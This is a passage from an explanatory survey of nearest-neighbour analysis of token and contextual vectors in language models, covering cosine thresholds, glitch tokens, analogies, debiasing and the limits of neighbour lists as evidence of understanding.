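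Two rows of the embedding matrix can be close if the rest of the model can process their tokens in much the same way. Two rows of the unembedding matrix tend to be close if the model predicts their tokens in similar contexts. For example, "a" and "an" appear after similar text, so training should bring their unembedding rows together. But different words come after them, so their embedding rows have to differ enough for the model to predict the next word.

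Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found that in models with separate input and output matrices, a token's input row is usually close to perpendicular to its output row. This alone would not make the neighbours different, because rotating a whole matrix leaves every neighbour list unchanged. Papadimitriou and Jacob Prince instead compared the distances between words, which rotation does not affect, and found a fairly low correlation between the two matrices. The correlation was highest about 15% of the way through training, and higher for frequent words than for rare ones. The same word can therefore have quite different neighbours in the two matrices of one model, so a published list of neighbours should name the matrix it came from.

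If a model uses the same matrix for input and output, each row has to serve both purposes. The earlier comparison of OLMo-1B's matrices showed that a shared matrix looks much more like an output matrix than an input matrix.

### A few close neighbours among nearly perpendicular vectors

In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the embedding matrices of eight open models. Four are diffusion models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a noisy or masked draft. For each model, they drew 4,096 tokens at random and computed the cosine of each with every other ordinary token in the vocabulary, without centring the vectors.

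| Model | Mean cosine, all pairs | Mean cosine with nearest neighbour | Neighbours above 0.3 | Neighbours above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 0.017 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.027 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
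| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.43 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 0.020 | 0.47 | 8.1 | 0.91 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.49 | 12.3 | 1.42 |

The last two columns give the average number of neighbours per token. In every model, at least 94.8% of pairs of token vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

Qwen3-8B's average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.23 is far above chance, though it may look low to someone used to word2vec. If token vectors with 4,096 coordinates pointed in random directions, most cosines would be within 0.03 of zero. The nearest of 130,000 tokens would have a cosine of about 0.07, less than a third of the Qwen3-8B average.

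However, the average token in Llama 3.1 8B has fewer than two neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, so most places in a list of ten go to more distant tokens. These can still be informative, since a cosine of 0.15 is almost seven standard deviations above the mean for that model. But the list is likely to get worse towards the end. These figures are for tokens sampled uniformly from the vocabulary, most of which are rare, so common words may have closer neighbours.

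### Models with high cosines throughout

Guha computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors within the embedding matrix of each of 45 open models, and set a threshold for each model at the mean plus two standard deviations. Cosines below this threshold are ordinary for that model. The threshold for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.055, and Jia and colleagues' figures give the same value.

The threshold is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. The 14 are mostly models with shorter vectors, including the smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

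| Model | Coordinates | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 0.090 |

Nearly all the models with high thresholds share one matrix between input and output. A likely reason is that the rows of an output matrix, including a shared one, tend to have a large component in common (see the section on measures of closeness). Sharing is not the whole explanation, because some models with separate matrices also have high thresholds, and a few with shared matrices, including larger Gemma models, have low ones. Guha does not settle on a cause.

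The same cosine can therefore be strong evidence that two tokens are related in one model and weak evidence in another, even when both models come from one developer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of 0.28 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean, so the tokens are almost certainly related. In Llama 3.2 3B, 0.28 is below the threshold, and the tokens may be unrelated. In Gemma 7B, almost any two tokens have a high cosine. Centring matters much more for models like this, but it is useful to compare a cosine with the model's own mean and standard deviation in any model.

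### Capitals, spaces and plurals

For a word like "cat", the nearest tokens in a language model are often "Cat" and "cats" rather than the names of other animals. Guha found that some tokens were the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, which were mostly capitalised or inflected forms of the same word. The tokens "cat" and "dog" were less close to each other than such forms were. Guha suggests that related words each point partly towards a shared direction, such as "animal", rather than directly towards each other, but calls this speculative.

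Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured how common such variants are. For each of six open models, Hu linked every pair of tokens whose input rows had a cosine above a cutoff, chosen so that the average token had between 1.4 and 2.6 links. Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces, and 34% to 45% of the small groups of linked tokens contained only variants of one string. The tokens with the most links were also of no use to a reader, since at least 99 of the top 100 in every model contained no letter or digit and were combinations such as a closing bracket and a line break.

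A program can remove most of this clutter before it takes the top $k$:

1. Drop tokens that contain no letter and, if the question is about words, those that are only fragments of words.
2. Remove surrounding spaces and capitals from the remaining tokens, and keep only the closest token for each resulting string.
3. Drop the string that matches the query.
4. If plurals and other inflections still crowd the list, reduce every word to its dictionary form and merge again.

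Suppose the ten nearest tokens to "cat" are "Cat", "CAT", "cat" with a preceding space, "Cat" with a preceding space, "cats", "Cats", "dog", "kitten", "feline" and "dogs". The third step leaves "cats", "dog", "kitten", "feline" and "dogs". The fourth leaves only "dog", "kitten" and "feline", so the program has to look further down the ranking to fill the list. A drawback of the merging is that it treats "Polish" and "polish" as one word.

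After variants were merged, Hu's network still had a distinctive structure of many small groups. The largest group of connected tokens held 2.9% to 11.9% of the merged vocabulary, compared with 22% to 63% for random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Hu did not establish what the remaining groups have in common.

He and colleagues provide better evidence that categories reflect more than spelling. They trained probes to recognise 35 WordNet categories from the output rows of Pythia-160M. By the end of training, the median accuracy was 0.874, where guessing would score 0.5. It was still 0.841 when they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split between training and test words. However, a probe can use directions that have little influence on a neighbour list, so this does not guarantee that the nearest neighbours of "dog" will be mostly animals.

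### What the links do not predict

Hu also tested whether the models tend to move from a token to one of its neighbours as they write, and found that they rarely do. Depending on the model, 0.07% to 9.1% of consecutive tokens were linked. In five of the six models, this share was lower than when Hu shuffled the same tokens into a random order. This makes sense if neighbours are alternatives for the same place in a sentence, since a writer who has just used "cat" seldom needs "Cat" next.

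In another experiment, Hu turned every input row of Qwen3-8B by about 8 degrees, so each row kept a cosine of 0.99 with its original. Turning the rows in random directions removed 9% of the links, while turning them away from their neighbours removed 92%. Such a small turn can remove so many links because the cosines between neighbours are low to begin with. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart. If each turns 8 degrees directly away from the other, the angle becomes 89 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.02.

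The model remained fluent after both edits. On two prompts, the resulting texts were indistinguishable in repetitiveness and in how often they moved between linked tokens of the original network. Two prompts and a few coarse statistics cannot rule out subtler damage, but the experiment suggests that a model can write normally without most of its close neighbours, even if they reflect something it learned.

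Further training also seems to change the neighbours little. DeepSeek made one of the models by training Qwen3-8B's base model on text written by a stronger model. The resulting model's input rows have an average cosine of 0.995 with those of Qwen3-8B, and the two models have almost identical figures in Jia and colleagues' table. A fine-tuned model's neighbour list therefore mostly reflects the original model's training.

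### Groups in the output matrix

One can look for the main groups of tokens in a matrix without starting from a query word. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the output matrices of three models. Each component gives every token a score, and the 20 tokens with the highest scores form a group. The calculation takes five lines of code and does not require running the model. The table shows some of the groups and the average cosine between the members of each.

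| Model | Tokens in the group | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | punctuation, "and", "the", "for" | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "INTERNAL", "VALID", "RESULT", "REQUIRED" | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | old spellings with a long s, such as "itſelf" | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | French plural adjectives, such as "sauvages" and "actuels" | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "Ironically", "obviously", "needlessly", "inevitably" | 0.28 |
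| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | 0.64 |

The groups with the highest average cosine share a script or a spelling convention. The adverbs in the fifth row are much closer in meaning, but their average cosine is among the lowest. A high cosine therefore does not reliably indicate that a group is semantically interesting.

The adverbs' 0.28 is also below Guha's threshold of 0.35 for Gemma 2 2B, so it would be unremarkable for two arbitrary tokens in that model. The scores are not adjusted for row length, so a token with a long row can enter a group more easily.

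Miyashita takes the old spellings as a sign that Gemma's training text included many digitised historical documents. The tokens' presence in the vocabulary does suggest that whoever built it used such documents. But the high cosine similarity may be due to the tokens' rarity instead. They must be rare in modern text, and tokens that a model hardly ever has to predict tend to end up close together whatever they mean.

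### Tokens that the model barely learned

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins sorted the token vectors of two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, into clusters, most of which were reasonably coherent. They expected the token nearest the centre of each cluster to represent its theme, but found strange strings instead, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they report that the same tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), kept turning up for different clusters and were the ones closest to the average of the whole vocabulary.

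The string seems to have been a Reddit username. In a comment on the first post, a reader linked the strange tokens to a forum whose members count upwards together, some of them posting tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. The names probably appeared so often in the text used to build the vocabulary that they were given their own tokens. The developers then seem to have filtered such comments out of the model's training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, also attribute these "glitch tokens" to a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* supports this for GPT-2, finding that many of the 141 glitch tokens Rumbelow and Watkins identified never occur in nine billion tokens of similar web text.

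How training affects such a token's vector depends on the matrix. In a separate embedding matrix, the prediction loss never corrects the token's row, so the row keeps its random direction. Many training procedures also pull all weights towards zero, which gradually shrinks the row. The token's nearest neighbours are random, and their cosines are not far above the chance level, which was about 0.07 in the earlier example.

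In an output matrix, a token that is never the right answer gets only the pushes away from the contextual vector $h$, in proportion to the probability $p$ that the model gives it. With simple gradient steps of size $\eta$, its row after many predictions is

$$w_{\text{end}} = w_{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_t p_t\,h_t$$

If two such tokens have similar probabilities throughout training, the sum is nearly the same for both. Suppose their rows start at (0.02, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.02), with a cosine of −0.8, and that the pushes add up to (−0.6, −0.8). The rows end at (−0.58, −0.81) and (−0.61, −0.78), with a cosine of 0.999, so the tokens have become nearest neighbours even though neither ever occurred in the text.

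Another commenter on the post argued similarly that, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, its strange tokens get their vectors from being pushed away as wrong answers at the output. The commenter doubted that the clusters would generalise to models with separate matrices. These pushes also explain why GPT-2 hardly ever produces the tokens. *Measuring Affinity* found that the longer a row in GPT-2's output matrix is, the more negative its dot product tends to be with a fixed vector that the model adds just before scoring. Glitch tokens often have long rows, so this vector tends to lower their scores in every context. Their length also makes closeness to the average an unreliable sign of a glitch token, and the direction of the row is probably a better one.

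Land and Bartolo's detection method analyses the vocabulary, computes indicators from the model's weights, and checks the candidates with prompts. Many vocabularies contain reserved entries that never appear in text, and these allow a simple check based on the weights. The average of their rows in the output matrix gives the direction in which unused tokens drift, and ordinary tokens close to that direction are candidates. Miyashita used a different score, based on the components of the output matrix, to find a Chinese glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B that users had already reported.

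The prompt check can be as simple as asking the model to repeat the token. Willison's blog entry *26th January 2025* (2025) describes someone trying this with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which variously responded to " Nameeee" as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model unchanged.

Anyone listing a token's nearest neighbours should check that the model can repeat the token. If it can't, the neighbours probably reflect how training treats unused rows of the embedding matrix.

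### How the lists change during training

Papadimitriou and Prince followed the matrices through 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. In Pythia, how closely the input rows matched human ratings of word similarity approached its final level within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps. Most of the grammatical measures, such as whether two words are the same part of speech, peaked early and then declined slightly.

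Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the pairs of words whose rows moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that this is a side effect of learning what the nouns mean, since singular and plural mean almost the same. It may also partly explain why inflected forms take up so much of a finished model's nearest-neighbour lists.

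Words of similar frequency also moved steadily closer together throughout training. Even some fairly common words kept traces of their random starting values. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 had lost all trace of these values.

The finished vectors reflected similarity much better than relatedness. For Pythia, the correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for pairs rated on similarity, such as "car" and "truck", and 0.21 for pairs rated on relatedness, such as "car" and "road". For GloVe, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. A transformer takes word order into account, as Collobert and Weston's network did, which may be why the nearest neighbours of its vectors are more often words of the same kind.

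### Neighbours of a single occurrence

To list the neighbours of one occurrence of a word, a program runs the model on a large collection of sentences, saves every token's vector at a chosen layer, and finds the saved vectors closest to the vector of that occurrence. Each neighbour is a word in a particular sentence. Other occurrences of the same word can fill the list, so counting distinct words helps.

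Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, examined nearest neighbours in two kinds of translation system, a transformer and an older recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. They used 100,000 sentences not seen in training and found the ten nearest neighbours of each word occurrence. They counted how many of these were also neighbours of the word in the system's embedding matrix, and how many were listed in WordNet or its German counterpart as its synonyms, opposites, or more general or specific terms.

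| System | Direction | Also neighbours in the embedding matrix | Related in WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | English to German | 18% | 24% |
| Recurrent | German to English | 24% | 51% |
| Transformer | English to German | 37% | 67% |
| Transformer | German to English | 33% | 74% |

About two-thirds of the transformer's contextual neighbours were missing from the static list, so its layers had changed the neighbourhoods considerably. Most of the contextual neighbours were still related to the query in meaning. The systems differed most on nouns. When translating from English, the transformer's contextual neighbours of nouns overlapped with the static ones by 38%, compared with 14% for the recurrent network.

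These figures are probably better than current language models would produce. Training on translation brings synonyms together, as Hill and colleagues' lists showed, and the encoder reads the whole sentence before producing its vectors. A model that predicts the next token reads only the text so far, and its contextual vectors must also encode information about what comes next.

### Reading a contextual vector through a matrix

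A quicker method, which requires no collection of sentences, is to compare a contextual vector with the rows of one of the model's own matrices. The choice of matrix also affects the result here. For "France" at the end of "She moved from Spain to France", the embedding matrix may return "France" and similar words, at least in early layers. The unembedding matrix gives a prediction of the next token, such as a full stop or "in". Researchers call this use of the unembedding matrix the logit lens.

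The guess in early layers can still change. Hu recorded the layer from which the logit lens consistently gave the model's final answer. In gpt-oss-20B, the median was 87% of the way through the layers. The share of tokens that settled only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. A list from a middle layer can therefore differ a good deal from what the model writes.

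Euclidean distance is particularly unsuitable for these comparisons because contextual vectors and matrix rows can have very different lengths. For a contextual vector $s$ and a row $e$, the squared distance is $|s|^2 + |e|^2 - 2\,s \cdot e$, and only the last two terms differ between rows. If $s$ is very short, the last term is small and the shortest rows are the nearest. If $s$ is very long, the last term dominates and the ranking is the same as for the dot product.

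Jia and colleagues prove that shrinking a vector can change its nearest neighbour even if its direction stays the same. For example, suppose the rows are (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and a vector $s$ starts at (2, 0). Once $s$ shrinks below 58% of its original length, (0.5, 0.5) becomes the nearer row. At (0.4, 0), the Euclidean distances from $s$ to the two rows are 1.6 and 0.51, while the cosines are still 1 and 0.71.

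### Image tokens

Many language models now accept images. A vision network divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a projector then converts these into vectors that the language model can take as input alongside its word tokens. These image tokens have no entries in the vocabulary, so nobody can look up what they stand for.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, look for the rows of the embedding matrix with the highest cosine similarity to each image token. They use the embedding matrix instead of the logit lens because the logit lens cannot separate information already in the image token from information the language model added.

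To test the method, they used photographs in which people had labelled the objects, and checked whether each label was among the five nearest tokens for any image token. In the early and middle layers of several models, the method found more of the labels than the logit lens did. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but the absolute scores are harder to interpret. An image can have hundreds of tokens, each with five neighbours, so a common label has many chances to match by accident. Repeating the test with the labels of a different photograph would show how often that happens.

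Only about 60% of the image tokens carried information specific to the image. The rest were much the same for every picture, and their nearest neighbours were often punctuation or fragments of words. One group was closest to "igh" and another to "jav". An unreadable neighbour is weak evidence by itself that a vector is empty, since every vector has a nearest neighbour and the vocabulary may lack a suitable word. Fan and colleagues therefore removed these two groups from the input of LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model for images and text. Its average score on a range of tests went from 52.7 to 52.8.

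The informative tokens often combined several properties. When the researchers squeezed an object or a piece of writing into a single patch, one token could encode the object's identity, colour and shape, and any letters on it. The token's neighbours can include an object and a colour that are barely related, much as the neighbours of "tie" can include both clothing and football terms.

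## What neighbour lists miss and what they cannot establish

A neighbour list shows only which vectors are close overall, even when it is stable across training runs and far better than chance. People often conclude more from it, for example that a property missing from the list is missing from the vector, that a single measure settles what the vectors contain, that the model uses what the list shows, or that it understands the words.

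### Properties hidden by overall similarity

Two words can have a high cosine even if they differ in a property that makes up only a small part of each vector, as "hot" and "cold" do. Words that share such a property can also have a low cosine. Suppose "tiger" has the vector (3, 0, 1), "zebra" (3, 0, −1) and "rifle" (0, 3, 1), where the coordinates stand for animals, weapons and danger. The cosine between "tiger" and "zebra" is 0.8, and between "tiger" and "rifle" it is only 0.1, but a probe that uses only the third coordinate would group "tiger" with "rifle".

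Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, compared two ways of identifying which words have a property, such as being dangerous, from their word2vec vectors. For the first, they trained classifiers on words with and without the property. For the second, the neighbour method, they averaged the vectors of words known to have the property and classed the words closest to that average as having it too. They tried between 100 and 1,000 neighbours, far more than the usual ten, and reported the best result.

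The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a method finds most of the words with the property and wrongly includes few others. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows the score for answering "yes" for every word, calculated from the number of words with and without the property.

| Property | Neighbours | Best classifier | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
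| Dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Found in seas | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Made of wood | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Yellow | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Neighbours work well for finding things with wheels because most of them are vehicles, which are similar in other ways too. They work badly for cooking because it involves both food and utensils. Part of the gap comes from the limit of 1,000 neighbours in a vocabulary of three million, which can exclude many correct words. The classifier's lead on "dangerous" is less impressive given that always answering "yes" scores 0.77.

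Individual cases are more persuasive. The classifiers correctly labelled a unicycle as having wheels and a sled as not having them, and a rhinoceros as dangerous and a zebra as not dangerous. They also labelled cocaine as dangerous, although its vector is far from the average vector for dangerous things.

However, a classifier can score well without detecting the property it is tested on. Many of the words for things not made of wood named animals and foods, so the classifier for "made of wood" could score well by telling those apart from furniture. For "dangerous", the best classifier still scored 0.86 on a smaller set of words without this bias. The low score for "yellow" may mean that text seldom reveals colour, as Sommerauer and Fokkens expected, but the classifier had only 24 examples of yellow things to train on.

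Another way to recover a property is to project words onto a line between two opposites. To order animals by size, one subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "big" and takes the dot product of each animal's vector with the result. This compares "mouse" and "elephant" only by their positions along the line, regardless of their overall similarity. *Semantic projection* (2018) reports that the method recovers human judgements for a range of categories and properties, including size, intelligence and danger.

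### The arrangement of a whole category

A neighbour list shows only the words closest to one word, so it can also miss how a whole category is arranged. The list for "july" could contain ten of the other eleven months without revealing that the months form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports this circle both in word vectors learned from Wikipedia and in a large language model. Years form an open curve, and the positions of US states along the main directions among their vectors vary gradually across the map.

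They trace these shapes to a regularity in the text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. To see why this produces a circle, suppose the frequency of every seasonal word follows a wave over the year, 60% above its average at the peak and 60% below it six months later. If words are otherwise independent, two words whose peaks are $\Delta$ months apart occur together more often than chance by a factor of

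$$1 + 0.18\cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{12}$$

The factor is 1.18 for words that peak together, 1 for peaks three months apart and 0.82 for peaks six months apart. Its logarithm, the PMI, is close to $0.18\cos(2\pi\Delta/12)$, where $\Delta$ is the number of months between peaks. The dot product of two points on a circle of radius $r$, taken as vectors from its centre, is $r^2$ times the cosine of the angle between them. Vectors whose dot products match the PMI can therefore lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt{0.18}$, or about 0.42, with one full turn representing a year.

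Real co-occurrence counts combine a smooth wave with faster waves of smaller amplitude, which show up as ripples in the less important directions.

Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia counts and computed new vectors, with 1,000 coordinates each, for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, although "May", which is also a verb, had to be left out. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more with some months than others, which is enough to place the months in order. A handful of strongly seasonal words could restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not.

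### Analogies

Neighbour lists miss some of the structure in word vectors. The best-known evidence is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". If the same difference separates many pairs of words, the vectors encode the relation between the words in each pair. To test this, researchers usually take a pair such as "debug" and "debugging", subtract the first vector from the second, add the difference to the vector for "scream", and check whether "screaming" is the nearest word to the result.

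Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that a correct answer may depend little on the difference between the first two words' vectors. If "screaming" is already the nearest neighbour of "scream", adding almost any small vector will give the right answer. Across 14 kinds of analogy, using skip-gram vectors, the standard method averaged 60% correct, while simply returning the nearest neighbour of the third word averaged 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the difference instead of adding it gave the correct answer in 45% of cases.

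The standard method also excludes the three words in the question as answers. Without this rule, the nearest word was the third word itself in 93% of cases.

The standard method still beat the nearest neighbour for every kind of analogy, so the difference between the vectors does contribute, though how much varies widely. Its reliability when an analogy is reversed also varies. Accuracy was 69% from US cities to their states but 17% from states to cities, probably because a state has many cities and no single difference can lead to all of them.

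Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why consistent differences arise at all. In their model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's co-occurrences independently. The ratio of a pair's co-occurrences to chance is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

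$$\mathrm{PMI}(i, j) = \sum_k \log P^{(k)}(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)})$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, and $P^{(k)}$ is the factor for that attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so for any context word, the difference between their PMI values is just the gender term. The difference for "man" and "woman" is the same. If the context word "dress" is three times as common, relative to chance, with feminine words as with masculine ones, both differences are log 3. Since this holds for every context word, the rows of the PMI table satisfy the analogy exactly, and so do vectors that reproduce the table.

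Real words have attributes that interact, but the result holds even with a good deal of noise. It also explains why an analogy persists after researchers remove the co-occurrences of its own word pairs, such as "king" with "queen". Thousands of other context words still provide information about gender.

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the method with human judgements of how similar two relations are in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*. The method matched those judgements better for some relations than for others, and they attribute part of the mismatch to constraints that hold in any vector space. A failed analogy is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack the relation.

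### Why one measure of bias was not enough

Nearest neighbours showed something about gender bias that a common measure had missed. That measure was the dot product of a word's vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One method of "debiasing" removed the direction of that difference from the vectors of all words that are not gendered by definition. Another trained GloVe to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias.

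In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that stereotyped words stayed together after debiasing. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because a single direction contributes little to most cosines. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of −0.3 along the gender direction. That direction contributes 0.09 to the cosine. Removing it gives both words a gender-bias score of zero, but it leaves a dot product of 0.51 and squared lengths of 0.91, so the cosine falls only to 0.51/0.91, or 0.56.

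To measure the remaining bias, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards each gender in the original vectors and used a program to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table gives the percentage of words that each method matched to the gender they were originally biased towards. Guessing would give about 50%.

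| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | Gender coordinate dropped: standard GloVe | Gender coordinate dropped: debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |

They also proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its neighbours that had a male or female bias in the original vectors. For the method that removed the direction, the correlation between this share and the word's original bias was 0.74 before debiasing and 0.69 afterwards.

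The clusters may partly reflect topic. The words with a strong male bias included "teammates" and "knee_surgery", while those with a strong female bias included "breastfeeding" and "diets". Words about sport would group together even if gender had no influence on their vectors. But a program that screens job applications could still learn to prefer words associated with men, even if their vectors have no component along the gender direction.

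The neighbour measure also cannot detect bias that the original gender direction never captured, because its labels come from that direction. Cosines depend on how the vectors were produced and scaled, so the vectors may still contain the unwanted information even if a correction makes their neighbour lists look cleaner.

### Whether a model uses what the list shows

Programs whose word vectors have good neighbours often perform well, but this correlation does not establish that the programs rely on those neighbours. More training text, for example, could improve both. A more informative test is to change the vectors, keep everything else the same, and measure how performance changes.

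Whitaker, Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance*, did this with word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors. They created versions that kept less and less of the original geometry:

- Some versions shifted, rotated, reflected or rescaled all the vectors.
- One version kept only each word's cosine distances from the 10,000 most frequent words.
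- Another kept only each word's five nearest neighbours.
- A final version replaced the vectors with random ones.

For the version that kept only neighbours, they linked each word to its five nearest neighbours, with or without the original cosines as weights, and learned new vectors from random walks along the links. A word's new vector thus depended only on which words were its neighbours and which were theirs, and on the cosines if the links were weighted.

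They then trained programs on five tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Vectors rebuilt from neighbours recovered most of the original performance. The rebuilt vectors did much worse on tests that used them directly, such as comparing cosines with human ratings of similarity. Adding more distant neighbours lowered performance on the five tasks, probably because some rare words gained hundreds of links to other rare words ("chanterelle" gained 819).

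The version that kept the cosine distances did worse on the tasks than the one that kept only neighbours, even though it started with more information. This may be because compressing 10,000 distances back into a short vector lost some of that information, so the experiment does not fully separate the value of near neighbours from the quality of the reconstruction.

Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier had used the same idea with skip-gram and ten neighbours per word in *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features* (2017).

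| Task | Original vectors | Rebuilt from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organisations (F1) | 87.56 | 86.66 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 82.34% | 81.15% |

The losses are small, but without a score for random vectors, it is hard to know how much the learned vectors mattered. The program that found names also learned from spelling, which could have compensated for poor vectors.

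These experiments show that neighbours contain enough information for a program to learn a task well. The researchers trained a new program on each set of vectors, so the results do not show that an existing language model relies on its neighbours. Hu's edit of Qwen3-8B is a more direct test of that, and the model remained fluent after losing most of its close neighbours.

The circle of months shows why it matters to test the model itself. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle, as one might guess.

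They established this by finding the small set of directions in a contextual vector that held the result, copying only that part from one prompt to another, and letting the model continue. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across the month prompts, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. When they copied sums from addition problems into questions about months, the model gave the corresponding month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

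The model combined the two numbers around layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find the circle at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer, until layers 22 to 25. The circle is real, but the model therefore does not use it for the addition. It may still matter when the model converts the sum into a month.

### Reading human values from neighbours

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, used neighbour lists as evidence about understanding. They argue that an AI system can reliably recognise threats to human values only if it understands those values, can reason about people's intentions and can represent the effects of actions. They compared the neighbours of three value words in word2vec, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method based on word counts.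 The table gives the first five neighbours, spelled as in the paper.

| Query | LSA | word2vec | text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| dignity | respect, happiness, fellow, soul, solemn | dignified, decency, sanctity, compassion, humility | decency, honor, esteem, dignified, prestige |
| fairness | prosecuter, incriminate, fingerprinted, presumed, walden | impartiality, honesty, integrity, objectivity, decency | fair, unfair, justice, equitable, farness |
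| well-being | disengagement, 1935, controversy, medicare, needy | health, welfare, carers, heath, happiness | wellfare, thrivingness, happiness, healthiness, fellness |

Khamassi and colleagues conclude that the lists reflect limits in how language models may understand human values. One reason they give is that "farness" resembles "fairness" in spelling rather than meaning. They also note that "welfare" and its old spelling "wellfare" have different cosines with "well-being".

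The lists only weakly support this conclusion. Khamassi and colleagues describe the third set of vectors as GPT-4's, but they come from text-embedding-3-large, a separate model that OpenAI offers for tasks such as search. These vectors are not rows of GPT-4's embedding matrix and do not show what GPT-4 computes when it reads about a violation of someone's dignity. The candidate neighbours came from a dictionary, which may explain why rare words like "thrivingness" and "fellness" rank so high. The study also has no matching lists from people to show how far the models' neighbours differ from human associations.

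Judging a model's understanding by its neighbour lists also gives an implausible result when the lists are good. Word2vec's neighbours for "fairness" are arguably the best in the table, but few people would conclude that word2vec understands fairness better than a modern chatbot does. If that conclusion doesn't follow from a sensible list, an odd word in another list is not enough to rule out understanding.

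Their tests of chatbots are better evidence because they show what the systems do. In one, a wealthy family on a picnic lacks a pole for its canopy and asks two employees to take turns holding up the corner. The researchers asked the chatbots how often the two should alternate. ChatGPT and Copilot suggested schedules without objecting that the family was using a person as a pole, although both could explain why Kant thought it wrong to use people merely as a means. Gemini's answers varied between attempts, and in one it objected on grounds of dignity. The researchers tested a few scenarios on systems from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

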